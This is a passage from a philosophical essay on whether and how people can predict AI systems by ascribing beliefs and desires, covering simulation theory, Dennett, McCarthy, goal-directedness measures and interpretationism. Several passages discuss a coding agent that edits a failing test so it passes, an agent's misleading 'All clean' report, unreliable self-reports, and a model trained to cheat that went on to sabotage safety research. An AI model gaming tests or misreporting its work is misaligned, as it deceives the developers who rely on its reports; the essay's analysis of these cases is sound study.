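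Godfrey-Smith's view fits how engineers talk about AI systems fairly well. A programmer who says the agent "wants" the test to pass may only be predicting its behavior, as a driver does with the car ahead, and may have no opinion on whether anything inside it counts as a desire. Problems arise when a listener takes the same sentence as a claim about the agent's actual inner state, as a court would, or when the programmer shifts between the two construals without noticing. Godfrey-Smith's view explains how that can happen, but it doesn't settle which construal is right for a given system. It also doesn't guarantee good predictions, since a model can fit a system poorly even when its user makes no claims about what is inside.

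His basic proposal belongs with theory-theory, because his model is an imagined structure and not the predictor's own decision-making machinery. But he allows theory and simulation to work together. A person may know in general how beliefs, wants and moods interact without knowing what a particular set of them will lead to, and she can work that part out by running it off-line in her own head.

People may also have models of AI that contain no beliefs or desires. In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri imagine a user who asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and gets Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He might think the speaker believed he wanted Dylan. Or he might think the speech-to-text component garbled the request, or that it transcribed the request correctly and the search went wrong. The second kind of explanation still refers to inner representations,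 but it is closer to cognitive science than to everyday psychology. It is also more useful for a faulty speaker, because it gives the user a reason to check the transcript. Larghi and Datteri offer no data on how often ordinary users think this way.

### The lottery tickets

The best-known experimental objection to simulation theory comes from Stich and Nichols, who based it on work by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Someone in an office sold lottery tickets for a dollar each, handing some buyers a ticket and letting others choose their own. On the morning of the draw, he tried to buy the tickets back. On average, buyers who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96, and those who had chosen one asked for $8.67.

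Stich described this set-up to several large undergraduate classes and asked the students what they would do. Almost none of them predicted the result. If they had been simulating, they should have got it right, because their own decision-making presumably has the same quirk, just as an engineer testing a wing in a wind tunnel will see an oddity she didn't know about. But if they were applying a theory that contains nothing about chosen tickets, we would expect them to make this mistake. Stich and Nichols list similar cases. For example, shoppers judging a row of identical garments strongly preferred the ones on the right, which few people foresee.

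A show of hands in a lecture hall is weak evidence, so the critics ran a proper experiment. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues reasoned that if a capacity depends on simulation, a person's knowledge or ignorance of the subject should make no difference to it. They repeated Langer's set-up, filmed it, and asked other people to watch the film and predict the selling price. The sellers showed the effect, but the observers failed to predict it.

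Simulationists replied that nobody understood the effect well enough to use it as a test. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Choice or No Choice*, ran four experiments under the same conditions and never found a difference between chosen and unchosen tickets. They suspected that the effect depends on some unknown combination of factors, and that observers might miss one of them. They also suggested that people who see the seller on film might rely on his behaviour instead of simulating him. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, answered that the sellers in their own experiment did show the effect, however hard it is to reproduce, and that the observers saw everything on film. If seeing someone stops people from simulating them, simulation can't explain much everyday prediction, because people can usually see the person whose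 behaviour they are predicting.

Nichols and colleagues make the first point well, but an effect that careful researchers failed to find in four attempts is weak support for an argument about the human mind. They also had a better example. Loewenstein and Adler showed students a mug with the university's logo and asked some of them to imagine owning it and predict how much money they would sell it for. Then every student received a mug and a real offer to buy it. The students who had made a prediction expected to want $3.73 on average but wanted $5.40. Those who hadn't made one wanted $6.46. Because the students were predicting their own behavior, a difference between two people's minds can't explain the error.

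A simulationist can still attribute the wrong predictions to the input, because imagining that one owns a mug may not produce the attachment that comes with owning it. Nichols and colleagues think this would be fatal to simulation theory, since if imagination fails with a mug, it could hardly explain why people predict one another so well. That conclusion seems too quick, because imagination might reproduce reasoning very well and attachment badly. Heal's version in particular doesn't need to cover the mug or the lottery ticket, because in neither case does the owner's higher asking price follow from anything the owner has reason to believe.

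Her restriction helps less with an experiment on children that Stich and Nichols also describe. A child and a partner both saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one sweet into an opaque bag, out of sight of one of them, and told that one about the move. Four-year-olds who hadn't seen the move worked out what was in the bag, but when the partner hadn't seen it, most of them said that the partner didn't know. They had all the information they needed for a simulation and could make the inference themselves, yet most didn't attribute it to the partner. This is easy to explain if the children are using a theory that still lacks the rule "people learn things by inference".

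Neither side won outright, and many researchers now accept some mixture, in which people simulate the reasoning and use general knowledge for the rest. Nichols and colleagues find it plausible that people use their own sense of how a sentence sounds to predict whether others will find it ungrammatical. Stich and Nichols (1997) argue in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* that "simulation" covers too many different processes for it to be useful to ask which side wins.

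### What follows for short messages

If hearers simulate, Fodor's explanation of his phone call needs changing. On that view, the short message worked because two similar minds took the same next steps from the same words, and neither man needed a theory of the other. Such a message should fail when the speaker's mind works differently from the hearer's. This is an inference from simulation theory. Its founders, Goldman, Gordon and Heal, were writing about people and did not set out to show it.

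Versions of simulation theory differ on how similar the predictor and the target must be. The definition of simulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts requires the predictor to reuse the same type of mechanism that produced the target's state. On that definition, a person can't simulate a language model, because a brain and a transformer are different mechanisms. Heal thinks the definition shouldn't mention mechanisms. She imagines a mind with two separate decision-making systems, one for real beliefs and one for imagined ones, that follow exactly the same logic. She counts the second as simulating the first. By her standard, whether a person can simulate an AI system depends on whether it moves from one content to the next as a person would. If a user tells a chatbot that all Italians like pasta and that Maria is Italian, the user can predict the reply that Maria likes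 pasta, whatever mechanism produces it.

Simulation theory should therefore predict that short messages fail where the AI system's steps differ from a person's, and not simply because its parts are different. Theory-theory also predicts failures if the theory people use is false of AI, but the two accounts differ over what the mistakes should look like and how to correct them. Simulation theorists hold that people start by assuming that others are in the same state as themselves, and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. If so, people's mistakes should lean towards what they themselves would think or do. Learning a fact about AI systems could correct a mistaken theory, but someone who simulates also has to turn that fact into something she can imagine.

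### Generalising from one answer to the next

People who use an AI system constantly make predictions of this kind. When it answers one question correctly, they expect it to answer certain others correctly too. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 tasks. A computer model could predict the generalisations, but they matched the language models' actual performance poorly. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers to some questions had led people to trust them on others.

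In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux studied what people project onto AI. People who fail easy mathematics questions usually fail hard ones too, and people who can answer hard ones can usually answer easy ones. Participants applied this rule to an AI system's answers to mathematics questions. The rule misled them because, in that setting, a question's difficulty for people was uncorrelated with whether the AI got it right. A later version of the work added a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer if it was also unlike what a person might have said.

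These results fit the inference, but they don't show that people were simulating. A participant might have judged the AI's chances by how hard she found the question herself, which would be a form of simulation. Or she might have applied a theory that success on harder questions implies success on easier ones. Both would produce the same answers. The results do show that people can misjudge a system with different strengths when they rely on habits that work for judging other people.

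These results also come from models that have long been superseded. When a system answers nearly all the questions correctly, there is little room to make this mistake about those questions. The coding agents of 2026 suggest that people now make it about other tasks. A developer who sees an agent write difficult code correctly will naturally assume that it can also report correctly whether the code works, since reporting is much easier for a person than writing the code. But comparisons with agents' logs showed that their reports on their own work are much less reliable than the developer would assume.

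### A human-like character

The best argument that simulation should work on language models is that they learned from human writing. In *The persona selection model* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes that a model learns in pretraining to produce many characters, because predicting human writing requires predicting the people who wrote it and the people they wrote about. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to a persona, a character whose words and actions the model produces. If the persona is human-like, the user can predict it as she would predict a person in a novel, even though the network is nothing like a brain.

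The proposal helps explain why a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging safety research, even though the training rewarded only passing tests. Anthropic suggests that the training taught the model what sort of character it was playing, and someone who cheats at work may well be untrustworthy in other ways. Openly asking for the cheating during training largely removed the side effect, since cheating on request isn't a sign of bad character. Anthropic compares this with the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who plays a bully in the school play. A reader could have predicted the effect more easily by imagining the two children than by studying the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

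One result of this kind doesn't establish that the character explains everything the system does. Anthropic itself leaves open whether later training gives a model goals that don't belong to any character, and whether the proposal will hold as companies do more of that training. Reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that passes the check, even if no human character would have behaved that way. The more of a system's behaviour comes from this training, the less reason we have to expect that people can reproduce it in their imagination.

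There is another difficulty even if the proposal is entirely right. A human-like character is not necessarily like the reader. She still has to work out which character the model is producing, and a few lines of text may have changed it. She also has to allow for the character's abilities, which come from the network. The assistant may speak like a careful accountant and then make a mistake that no accountant would make, or give a different answer when the question has been slightly reworded. Imagining an accountant won't predict that. (Some philosophers use the idea of role play to argue that the system has no beliefs of its own, but a character can be predictable whether or not they are right.)

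### Simulating the agent that edited the test

In the invoice example, a programmer wants to predict what her agent will do when she asks it to make the failing test pass. She imagines getting the request herself. She would look for the bug in the function and reject any thought of changing the test, because she knows the test is there to catch errors in the invoice. So she predicts that the agent will fix the function, and she is wrong. She has used her own desires in the simulation without noticing, which is the error simulation theorists expect people to make.

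Suppose the programmer has read about reward for passing tests, and now imagines being a contractor who gets paid when the tests pass and will never see the customer. Changing the expected total would tempt this contractor, so she predicts the edit correctly. But she also imagines that he knows he is cheating and would leave the change out of his report or bury it. The model in the small *Truthgate* pilot disclosed its edit every time. A person who made the same edit would usually have a guilty secret, so the simulation leads her to expect one from the agent, whether or not it has anything like one. A programmer who relies on this method will look for concealment and may overlook an edit the agent has plainly described.

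The simulation also produces a single prediction, even though the agent may respond to the same request in different ways. Once the programmer has imagined a dishonest contractor, she expects him to be dishonest tomorrow, but the agent may edit the test on one run and repair the function on the next.

In other cases simulation works very well. For example, the agent that reported "All clean" had run a command that hid all but one line of the code checker's output. Anyone who imagines seeing only that line can understand the report. Gordon's routine is right for this case. A developer following it asks what the world looks like from the agent's position, which for a coding agent means the text that the harness has sent to the model. She can often read that text in the log. She doesn't have to guess at the agent's desires, and she could have drawn the same conclusion from that line herself.

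The edited test is harder because the step depends on the agent's goal, which the log doesn't record. To choose the right pretend desire, the programmer had to know how engineers had rewarded the model. To keep the simulation from adding a cover-up, she would have had to know how such models report their edits. She can't learn either fact by imagining herself in the agent's place.

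## When a belief-desire description earns its place

If the programmer can't predict her agent by imagining herself in its place, she needs another way to decide whether "it wanted the test to pass" is worth saying. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed tests for this since the 1970s. In the more useful ones, she compares the sentence with other descriptions by how much each predicts and how short it is, and checks whether a plain rule that mentions no beliefs or desires would do as well.

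### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief to machines. He considers an ascription legitimate if it tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a human being. It is useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. A legitimate ascription may therefore not be useful. McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs was easiest to justify for simple machines whose workings we know, and most useful for things whose workings we hardly know.

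McCarthy's example of a legitimate but nearly useless ascription is a thermostat. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. He admitted that nobody needs such a description to understand a thermostat, and that he made the claim partly to provoke. The benefit he saw was that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, though they measure temperature in many different ways.

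The benefit is larger for more complicated machines. McCarthy describes a computer that divides its time among many users but won't run one user's program. We might guess that the computer believes the user doesn't want to run the program, has just run it, or has used up his quota. A technician can often check these guesses while knowing very little about how the system works inside.

McCarthy argued that even someone who has the complete program has reasons to describe it by beliefs and goals. The program's current state is usually hard to observe, a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, and no number of simulated runs can establish a general statement about what the program does. He added that the beliefs and goals are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which makes them useful for debugging. The first three reasons also apply to a trained network, but the last doesn't,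 because nobody designed the network's computations.

McCarthy judged sets of beliefs and goals as a whole. A good set includes the obvious consequences of its members, changes sensibly as information comes in, and is mostly consistent. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Any statements it makes should be among its beliefs, unless the observer also ascribes a goal that involves lying. The set should also be economical, which rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone. He thought Dennett had broken this rule with chess computers. The programs of the time, McCarthy argued, had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which explained many of their weaknesses.

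More than one set of beliefs and desires may be reasonably good. McCarthy's solution is that a machine believes something only if every such set includes it. In the invoice case, any sensible observer will say the agent believes that changing 100 to 90 would make the test pass. But the edit fits several desires, so by McCarthy's rule, a programmer who has seen only this edit can ascribe the belief but should not yet ascribe a particular desire.

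### Real patterns

McCarthy asked for economy without saying how to measure it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) measured it in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety black or white dots, so sending one dot by dot takes 900 bits. The same program made all six by printing alternating black and white blocks and then changing some of the dots at random. When few dots are changed, the sender can save many bits by transmitting "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ..." In the worst picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this saves nothing, and a viewer sees only speckle.

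Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description can contain errors. To send an image of bars in which some dots are wrong, a sender who needs every dot describes the bars and lists the exceptions, one who needs less detail gives only the error rate, and one who needs only the bars ignores the errors. Dennett thinks folk psychology describes a real pattern in this sense, although it is often wrong. Astrologers also think they see patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

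He also rules out the trick of naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter, which is much shorter than 900 bits. This works only if the receiver already has the six pictures. A system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from dots to minds. It is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it turns on. Otherwise it turns off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the whole grid perfectly.

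Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider, made of five cells, moves diagonally across the grid. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer from gliders and other such pieces and program it to play chess against itself. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would need about 10¹³ cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen three kilometres wide.

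An observer could predict this grid by applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Once she knows which shapes stand for which chess moves, she could instead work out White's best move and predict the corresponding shapes. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or a stray glider may wreck the machine. But she can get an answer in her head within a minute, which saves so much work that the method is useful even with a fair number of errors.

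McCarthy had already used the same game for a related argument, in which he imagined robots built out of Life cells that know the rule and the starting state of their whole world. They still can't calculate in advance what the other robots will do, because a simulation run inside that world is slower than the world itself. McCarthy claimed, while admitting he couldn't prove it, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. If he was right, an observer with complete knowledge of the physics would still need intentional description because its time is limited.

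McCarthy and Dennett disagreed about whether two good interpretations of the same system can conflict. McCarthy compared interpreting a system to solving a cryptogram, which hardly ever has two solutions unless it is very short. If people's behaviour allowed radically different interpretations, he argued, we would have noticed the ambiguity in people we know. Dennett thought good interpretations could conflict. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. They agree on most things but sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. If each is right in some of these disagreements and neither can find a pattern in his own errors, Dennett held, no deeper fact settles which of them has described her real beliefs.

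McCarthy expected that, with enough evidence, only one belief-desire description would fit well. That seems about right for people, since we have years of evidence about our friends. Dennett's possibility, that two different descriptions could fit equally well, is easier to take seriously for a coding agent. A month of logs might fit "it wants the tests to pass" and "it wants the developer to approve" about equally well, with each description failing on different runs.

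Dennett's test is easy to pass, however. Any regular behaviour, even a clock's, can be described more briefly than by listing it. A belief-desire description is worth using only if it does better than other short descriptions of the same behaviour.

### A robot and its charger

In a made-up example of that comparison, an observer records 1,000 moves by a robot on an open five-by-five grid. Each move is north, south, east or west, which takes 2 bits to record, so the raw record is 2,000 bits long. Whoever receives a description can see where the robot is before each move and needs to know only which move it makes next.

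"It heads for the charger" is much shorter. Naming one cell out of 25 takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. Suppose the robot makes the predicted move 95% of the time. The sender then has to correct the other 5%, which means marking which moves were exceptions and saying which of the three remaining moves the robot made instead:

cost of corrections per move = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.05 log₂ 3 ≈ 0.366 bits

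Over 1,000 moves, this comes to about 366 bits.

An alternative description is a table that lists one move for each cell, such as "in the top left corner, go east", and doesn't mention the charger. With 25 cells at 2 bits each, the table takes 50 bits. If it is equally accurate, it needs the same 366 bits of corrections.

The shorter-looking goal description is incomplete, because the receiver also needs a planning rule to get any moves out of it, such as "compare the robot's position with the charger's and make a move that shortens the distance". Let this rule take c bits. Now suppose somebody puts the charger in a new place after every 100 moves, for ten places in all. The goal description then has to name ten cells, while the rival description needs ten tables.

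| Description | Charger in one place | Charger in ten places |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| A move for each cell | 50 + 366 = 416 bits | 500 + 366 = 866 bits |
| "It heads for the charger" | 4.6 + 366 + c ≈ 370 + c bits | 46 + 366 + c ≈ 412 + c bits |

With one charger position, the goal description is shorter only if c is below about 45 bits. That is less than six characters of ordinary computer text, and it's hard to see how anyone could spell out a planning rule in so little. With ten positions, c can be as high as about 454 bits, or some 56 characters, which is enough for a terse line of code. Each further position costs the goal description 4.6 bits and the tables another 50. (The goal description also predicts what the robot will do when the charger is somewhere new, which the tables don't.)

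All this assumes a receiver with no prior knowledge. A person who hears "it heads for the charger" already knows how something that wants to get somewhere will move, so c is close to zero and the goal description is shorter even for one charger position. Fodor's phone call was short for the same reason. People also use the planning rule for dogs, taxi drivers and one another, not just for this robot, so relying on it isn't the cheat with the six named pictures. But whether a belief-desire description earns its place still depends partly on what the listener already knows.

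In the 16 of 25 cells outside the charger's row and column, there is a tie, because two different moves bring the robot equally close to the charger. The figures assume that the planning rule determines which move to make (north or south before east or west, perhaps), that it also fixes a move from the charger's own cell, and that the robot follows it. If the robot instead has a separate fixed habit for each of the 16 cells, the table already includes these habits, but the goal description needs an extra bit for each. The break-even value of c then falls from 45 bits to about 29, or from 454 to about 294 with ten positions. If the robot in effect flips a coin at every tie, no description can predict the result, and each of these moves takes roughly one more bit whichever description the sender uses.

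The programmer can compare descriptions of her coding agent in the same way, if less exactly. Suppose that whenever a function returns a different number from the one a test expects, the agent copies the function's number into the test, and that it never games a test in any other way. One rule covers this, and "it wanted the test to pass" adds little, as with Bennett's thermostat. But suppose the agent sometimes edits the test, sometimes tells the test runner to skip it, and sometimes makes the function return 100 for every invoice. Each trick would need its own rule, while the desire for the test to pass covers all three. Runs in which the agent leaves the test failing and says so count against the description based on that desire, as errors the programmer has to correct.

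### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a probability. An observer watches a system's moves and considers two families of hypotheses. In one, the system is a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs. In the other it is an agent, which picks its moves to achieve some goal. If the observer starts out thinking both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

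P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent = Σᵤ wᵤ πᵤ(moves) and M_device = Σ_d w_d d(moves)

Here πᵤ(moves) is the probability that an agent with goal u would have made the observed moves, given what it could observe, and wᵤ is the weight the observer gives that goal in advance. The terms d(moves) and w_d are the corresponding probability and weight for a device. These probabilities relate directly to the robot's bits, because a sender can use a hypothesis that gives the record probability p to encode it in −log₂ p bits. The more probable hypothesis therefore also gives the shorter message.

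Orseau and colleagues don't expect perfect agents. Theirs make one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. When several moves are equally good, they share the probability:

π(move) = (1 − ε) / (number of best moves), if the move is one of the best

π(move) = ε / (number of other moves), if it isn't

That amounts to choosing at random between tied options. If a robot always breaks ties the same way, the habit therefore adds no support for describing it as an agent, but a device hypothesis can capture it.

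They tested the method on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was directly in front of them. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. It also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, since a purely reactive device would have been very unlikely to get there. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classed it as a device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the wall-follower's moves better than saying that it "wants to avoid walls".

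In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis fitted better if the observer considered only agents that keep the same goal throughout, but the agent hypothesis fitted much better if the observer also allowed agents to change goals occasionally. The same movement could therefore be classified either way, depending on which hypotheses the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their result as a subjective probability. The method also has to choose between the two families, so it gave a triangle that moved at random a 92% chance of being a device, although neither family described it well.

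Orseau and colleagues show that a goal description has only a limited advantage if the observer counts every possible computer program as a device. One of these programs runs a planner, and anyone can turn an agent into a device by giving that program the agent's goal. However long the record grows, the goal description can therefore beat the best device description by no more than the length of the planner program, which is the c of the charger example. This limit applies to an observer with unlimited computing time, which people are very far from having. Orseau and colleagues note that the limit matters much less if descriptions are also penalized for running time. They mention a network that can play Go well without looking ahead, taken from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. Described mechanically, the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it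 wants to win at Go" is easy to say and predicts a good deal.

### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance a given goal predicts a system's choices. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and it can see which. To compute the measure, a researcher goes through four steps:

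1. Choose a possible goal and express it as a utility function U, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For every average utility a mouse could achieve, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. These models range from a mouse that always gets the cheese, through one that wanders aimlessly, to one that never gets it. They assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does.
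3. Among these models, find the one that best predicts what the real mouse does.
4. Subtract the score that pure guessing would get.

As a formula:

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual behaviour and Π_U is the set of models from step 2. D is a decision, Pa_D is what the mouse can observe when it makes the decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the mouse really does. For a single decision, the models in Π_U make an option more probable the more utility it brings:

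π′(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_{d′} exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

When β is zero the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more often. A negative β makes it favour the worse options.

Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model does the same, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A random mouse has an MEG of zero, and so does any system that can't affect the outcome. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and they add that anyone who dislikes it can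 add a minus sign.

MEG doesn't compare the system with a device or penalise a description for having to specify a goal and a planning rule, both of which mattered for the robot. A robot that follows a stored table would get the same score as one that plans if they made the same moves. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts the behaviour well, but not that the goal description is better than a simple rule.

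One of their experiments shows how the measure can pick out a different goal from the one a system was built for. In a windy grid world with a cliff, they enlarged the target area from one square to four and computed the best behaviour for each size. The score for the intended goal fell as the target grew, because many other ways of behaving would also have reached it. When they had the program search for the goal that best explained the moves, the score stayed high, because the simulated agent always made for the nearest target squares, as if those were its only goal.

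Goal-directedness is harder to measure in language models. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input will look perfectly goal-directed if the goal can be "produce exactly these outputs". For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. For a coding agent, a researcher would need to choose outcomes in the files, such as whether the test passes and whether the invoice is right. If she measured only the test, she could miss a goal involving the invoice. She would also need to be able to test other behavior in the same environment, which is easy in a small grid and perhaps impossible in a large software project.

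### Does the score belong to the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They argue that if the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. They also ask how finely an observer should describe a goal. A tennis player who wants to win the match may play identically to one who wants to win by a certain margin. The formula also treats the mouse as the only decision-maker. If two mice are after the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

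The missing cheese is a minor problem. MEG gives that mouse a score of zero, but MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there isn't one. How finely to describe a goal is a more serious question. "It wants this test to pass" and "it wants this test to pass before the session ends" may both fit every run in the log, and MEG doesn't favour the simpler one because it doesn't account for the length of a description. The point about several decision-makers also matters in practice, since companies now run coding agents in teams.

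Still, a score that depends on a model can also be informative about the system. In Dennett's comparison, a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because of where the rocks are. How well a chart fits depends on both the chart and the coast. Rajcic and Søgaard have shown that "this agent is 80% goal-directed" means nothing by itself. The number becomes informative when the researcher also reports which goals she considered, in which situations, and against which rival descriptions.

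Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a newer method, by Everitt and colleagues, that seems better suited to language models because it separates what a system can do from what it uses its abilities for. The researchers first estimate the system's abilities in controlled settings, then work out the best result achievable with those abilities and compare it with the system's actual result. An agent that leaves the function broken because it can't find the bug would get a different result from one that could have fixed it but didn't, and a developer would want to know which one she has.

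### Interpretationism and quasi-belief

Interpretationism holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if it is well interpreted as having them, whatever is going on inside it. This is a stronger claim than those discussed so far, which concern only when it is useful to describe a system by beliefs and goals. *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita, 2026) quotes a standard formulation by the philosopher David Chalmers, on which a system believes something if its behaviour is interpretable as believing it. Roughly, this means that the interpretation makes sense of what the system does and helps to predict what it will do in a wide range of cases.

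Stated this way, the view leaves open whose interpretation counts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who apply interpretationism to language models, defend an objective version, in which a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation assigns to it, whether or not anyone has come up with that interpretation. If observers' opinions settled the matter instead, an agent could gain a desire because a journalist wrote that it had one. On the objective version, the chess player in the Game of Life would have been trying to win even if nobody had noticed that the cells were playing chess.

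An objective version needs an objective standard for "best", which is hard to find. In the robot example, the shortest description for a person differs from the shortest one for a listener who has no planning rule. Interpretationists can answer that accuracy and range matter more than brevity and depend less on the listener. They also need to account for Ella, whose two interpretations may be equally good. They could apply McCarthy's rule here too, so that Ella believes whatever all the best interpretations agree on and there is no further fact about what she believes.

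Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if it can be interpreted as believing something, and likewise for quasi-desires. These terms leave open whether the system has real beliefs or desires, a full psychology, or any consciousness. A programmer who says that her agent "quasi-wants" the test to pass gets the same predictions as she would from "wants".

DeVita objects to both views. He thinks interpretationism ascribes mental states far too freely, since it implies that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to survey the apartment for dust. He argues that, in people, words like "know" and "want" refer to states of a living mind and brain, and philosophers still disagree about what those states are. Using the same words for a machine suggests that it has those states too. He considers quasi-beliefs "psychological in name only" and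 worries that someone content with them may overlook rich states in an AI system that have no human counterpart.

DeVita's vacuum cleaner example is weaker than it looks. If the vacuum cleaner drives forward until it hits something and then turns, that rule predicts its path better than a desire to survey the room does, so an interpretationist who compares descriptions can refuse to ascribe the desire. Over-attribution is therefore less of a problem for an interpretationist who insists, as McCarthy did, on economy and on beliefs and goals that fit together than for someone who accepts the first mentalistic story that fits. But no short rule predicts Deep Blue's moves nearly as well as the assumption that it is trying to win. To object in that case, DeVita has to argue that predictive success isn't enough, which interpretationists deny.

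DeVita proposes replacing psychological words with what he calls cognitive graphs. In the graph for knowledge, a query goes to the system's base of information, which yields an output. The graph for belief adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and the graph for desire adds a ranking of the possible outputs by how well they serve some goal. These graphs avoid suggesting that a machine has human feelings, but the one for desire can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies the goal. To predict that the agent will get around a read-only test file, the programmer would have to fill in "a passing test" as the goal and then reason from it just as she would from a desire.

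### The giant lookup table

The best-known objection to interpretationism is a thought experiment that the American philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, about a machine nobody could build. Programmers write down and store every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. People who talked to it would find it informed, consistent and perhaps witty. They could predict its replies by treating it as a person with beliefs and desires, even though it only looks up lines and prints them.

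The tests in this section can't exclude a lookup table whose replies are all stored in advance. A description of the table's beliefs would be far shorter than the table itself, so it has the pattern Dennett describes. The table also behaves well in every situation anyone could put to it within an hour. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour therefore has to say that the table has beliefs, which most people find absurd.

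Some interpretationists accept the conclusion and distrust the intuition against it, because nobody has experience of a table that large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts only 100 tokens long, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if only a minute fraction of these texts made sense, there would be too many to store. Another reply is that the beliefs belong to the programmers who chose the lines, as they do with a recorded message. That is plausible, but it gives up the claim that behaviour is all that matters, because it depends on how the machine got its replies. The most natural fix is to require that the behaviour come from the right sort of inner process, but this also gives up that claim and moves some way towards representationalism.

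Chalmers can say that the table has quasi-beliefs without contradicting himself or giving anything up. But then, when he says a language model has quasi-beliefs, he hasn't yet said whether it is more like a person or more like the table.

A language model can't be Block's machine, because even a trillion weights are far too few to store 10⁴⁷⁰ texts, or any noticeable fraction of them. The model has to work out most of its replies from something far more compact. That need not include beliefs or goals, since a mass of memorised phrases and shallow rules would also be compact. The same doubt applies to the robot on its grid. If it has only ever met ten charger positions, it may plan its route to each, or somebody may have loaded it with ten tables, which would take up 500 bits of memory. Its 1,000 moves look the same either way, so the observer would have to look inside the robot to find out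 which it is.

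## Whether a mechanistic account rules out beliefs and goals

Many people think that what we know about the inner workings of language models already shows that they have no beliefs or goals. Engineers know what the network does, which is to predict the next token, and that seems to leave nothing in it that could be a belief or a goal. If they are right, it is false to say that a model "wanted the test to pass", even if that description predicts the model's behavior well.

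### The next-token argument

With its premises written out, the argument runs:

1. The way the network computes a probability for each next token fully explains everything a language model writes.
2. That explanation mentions no beliefs or goals.
3. If a full explanation of what a system does mentions no beliefs or goals, there is no reason to think the system has any.
4. So there is no reason to think that a language model has beliefs or goals.

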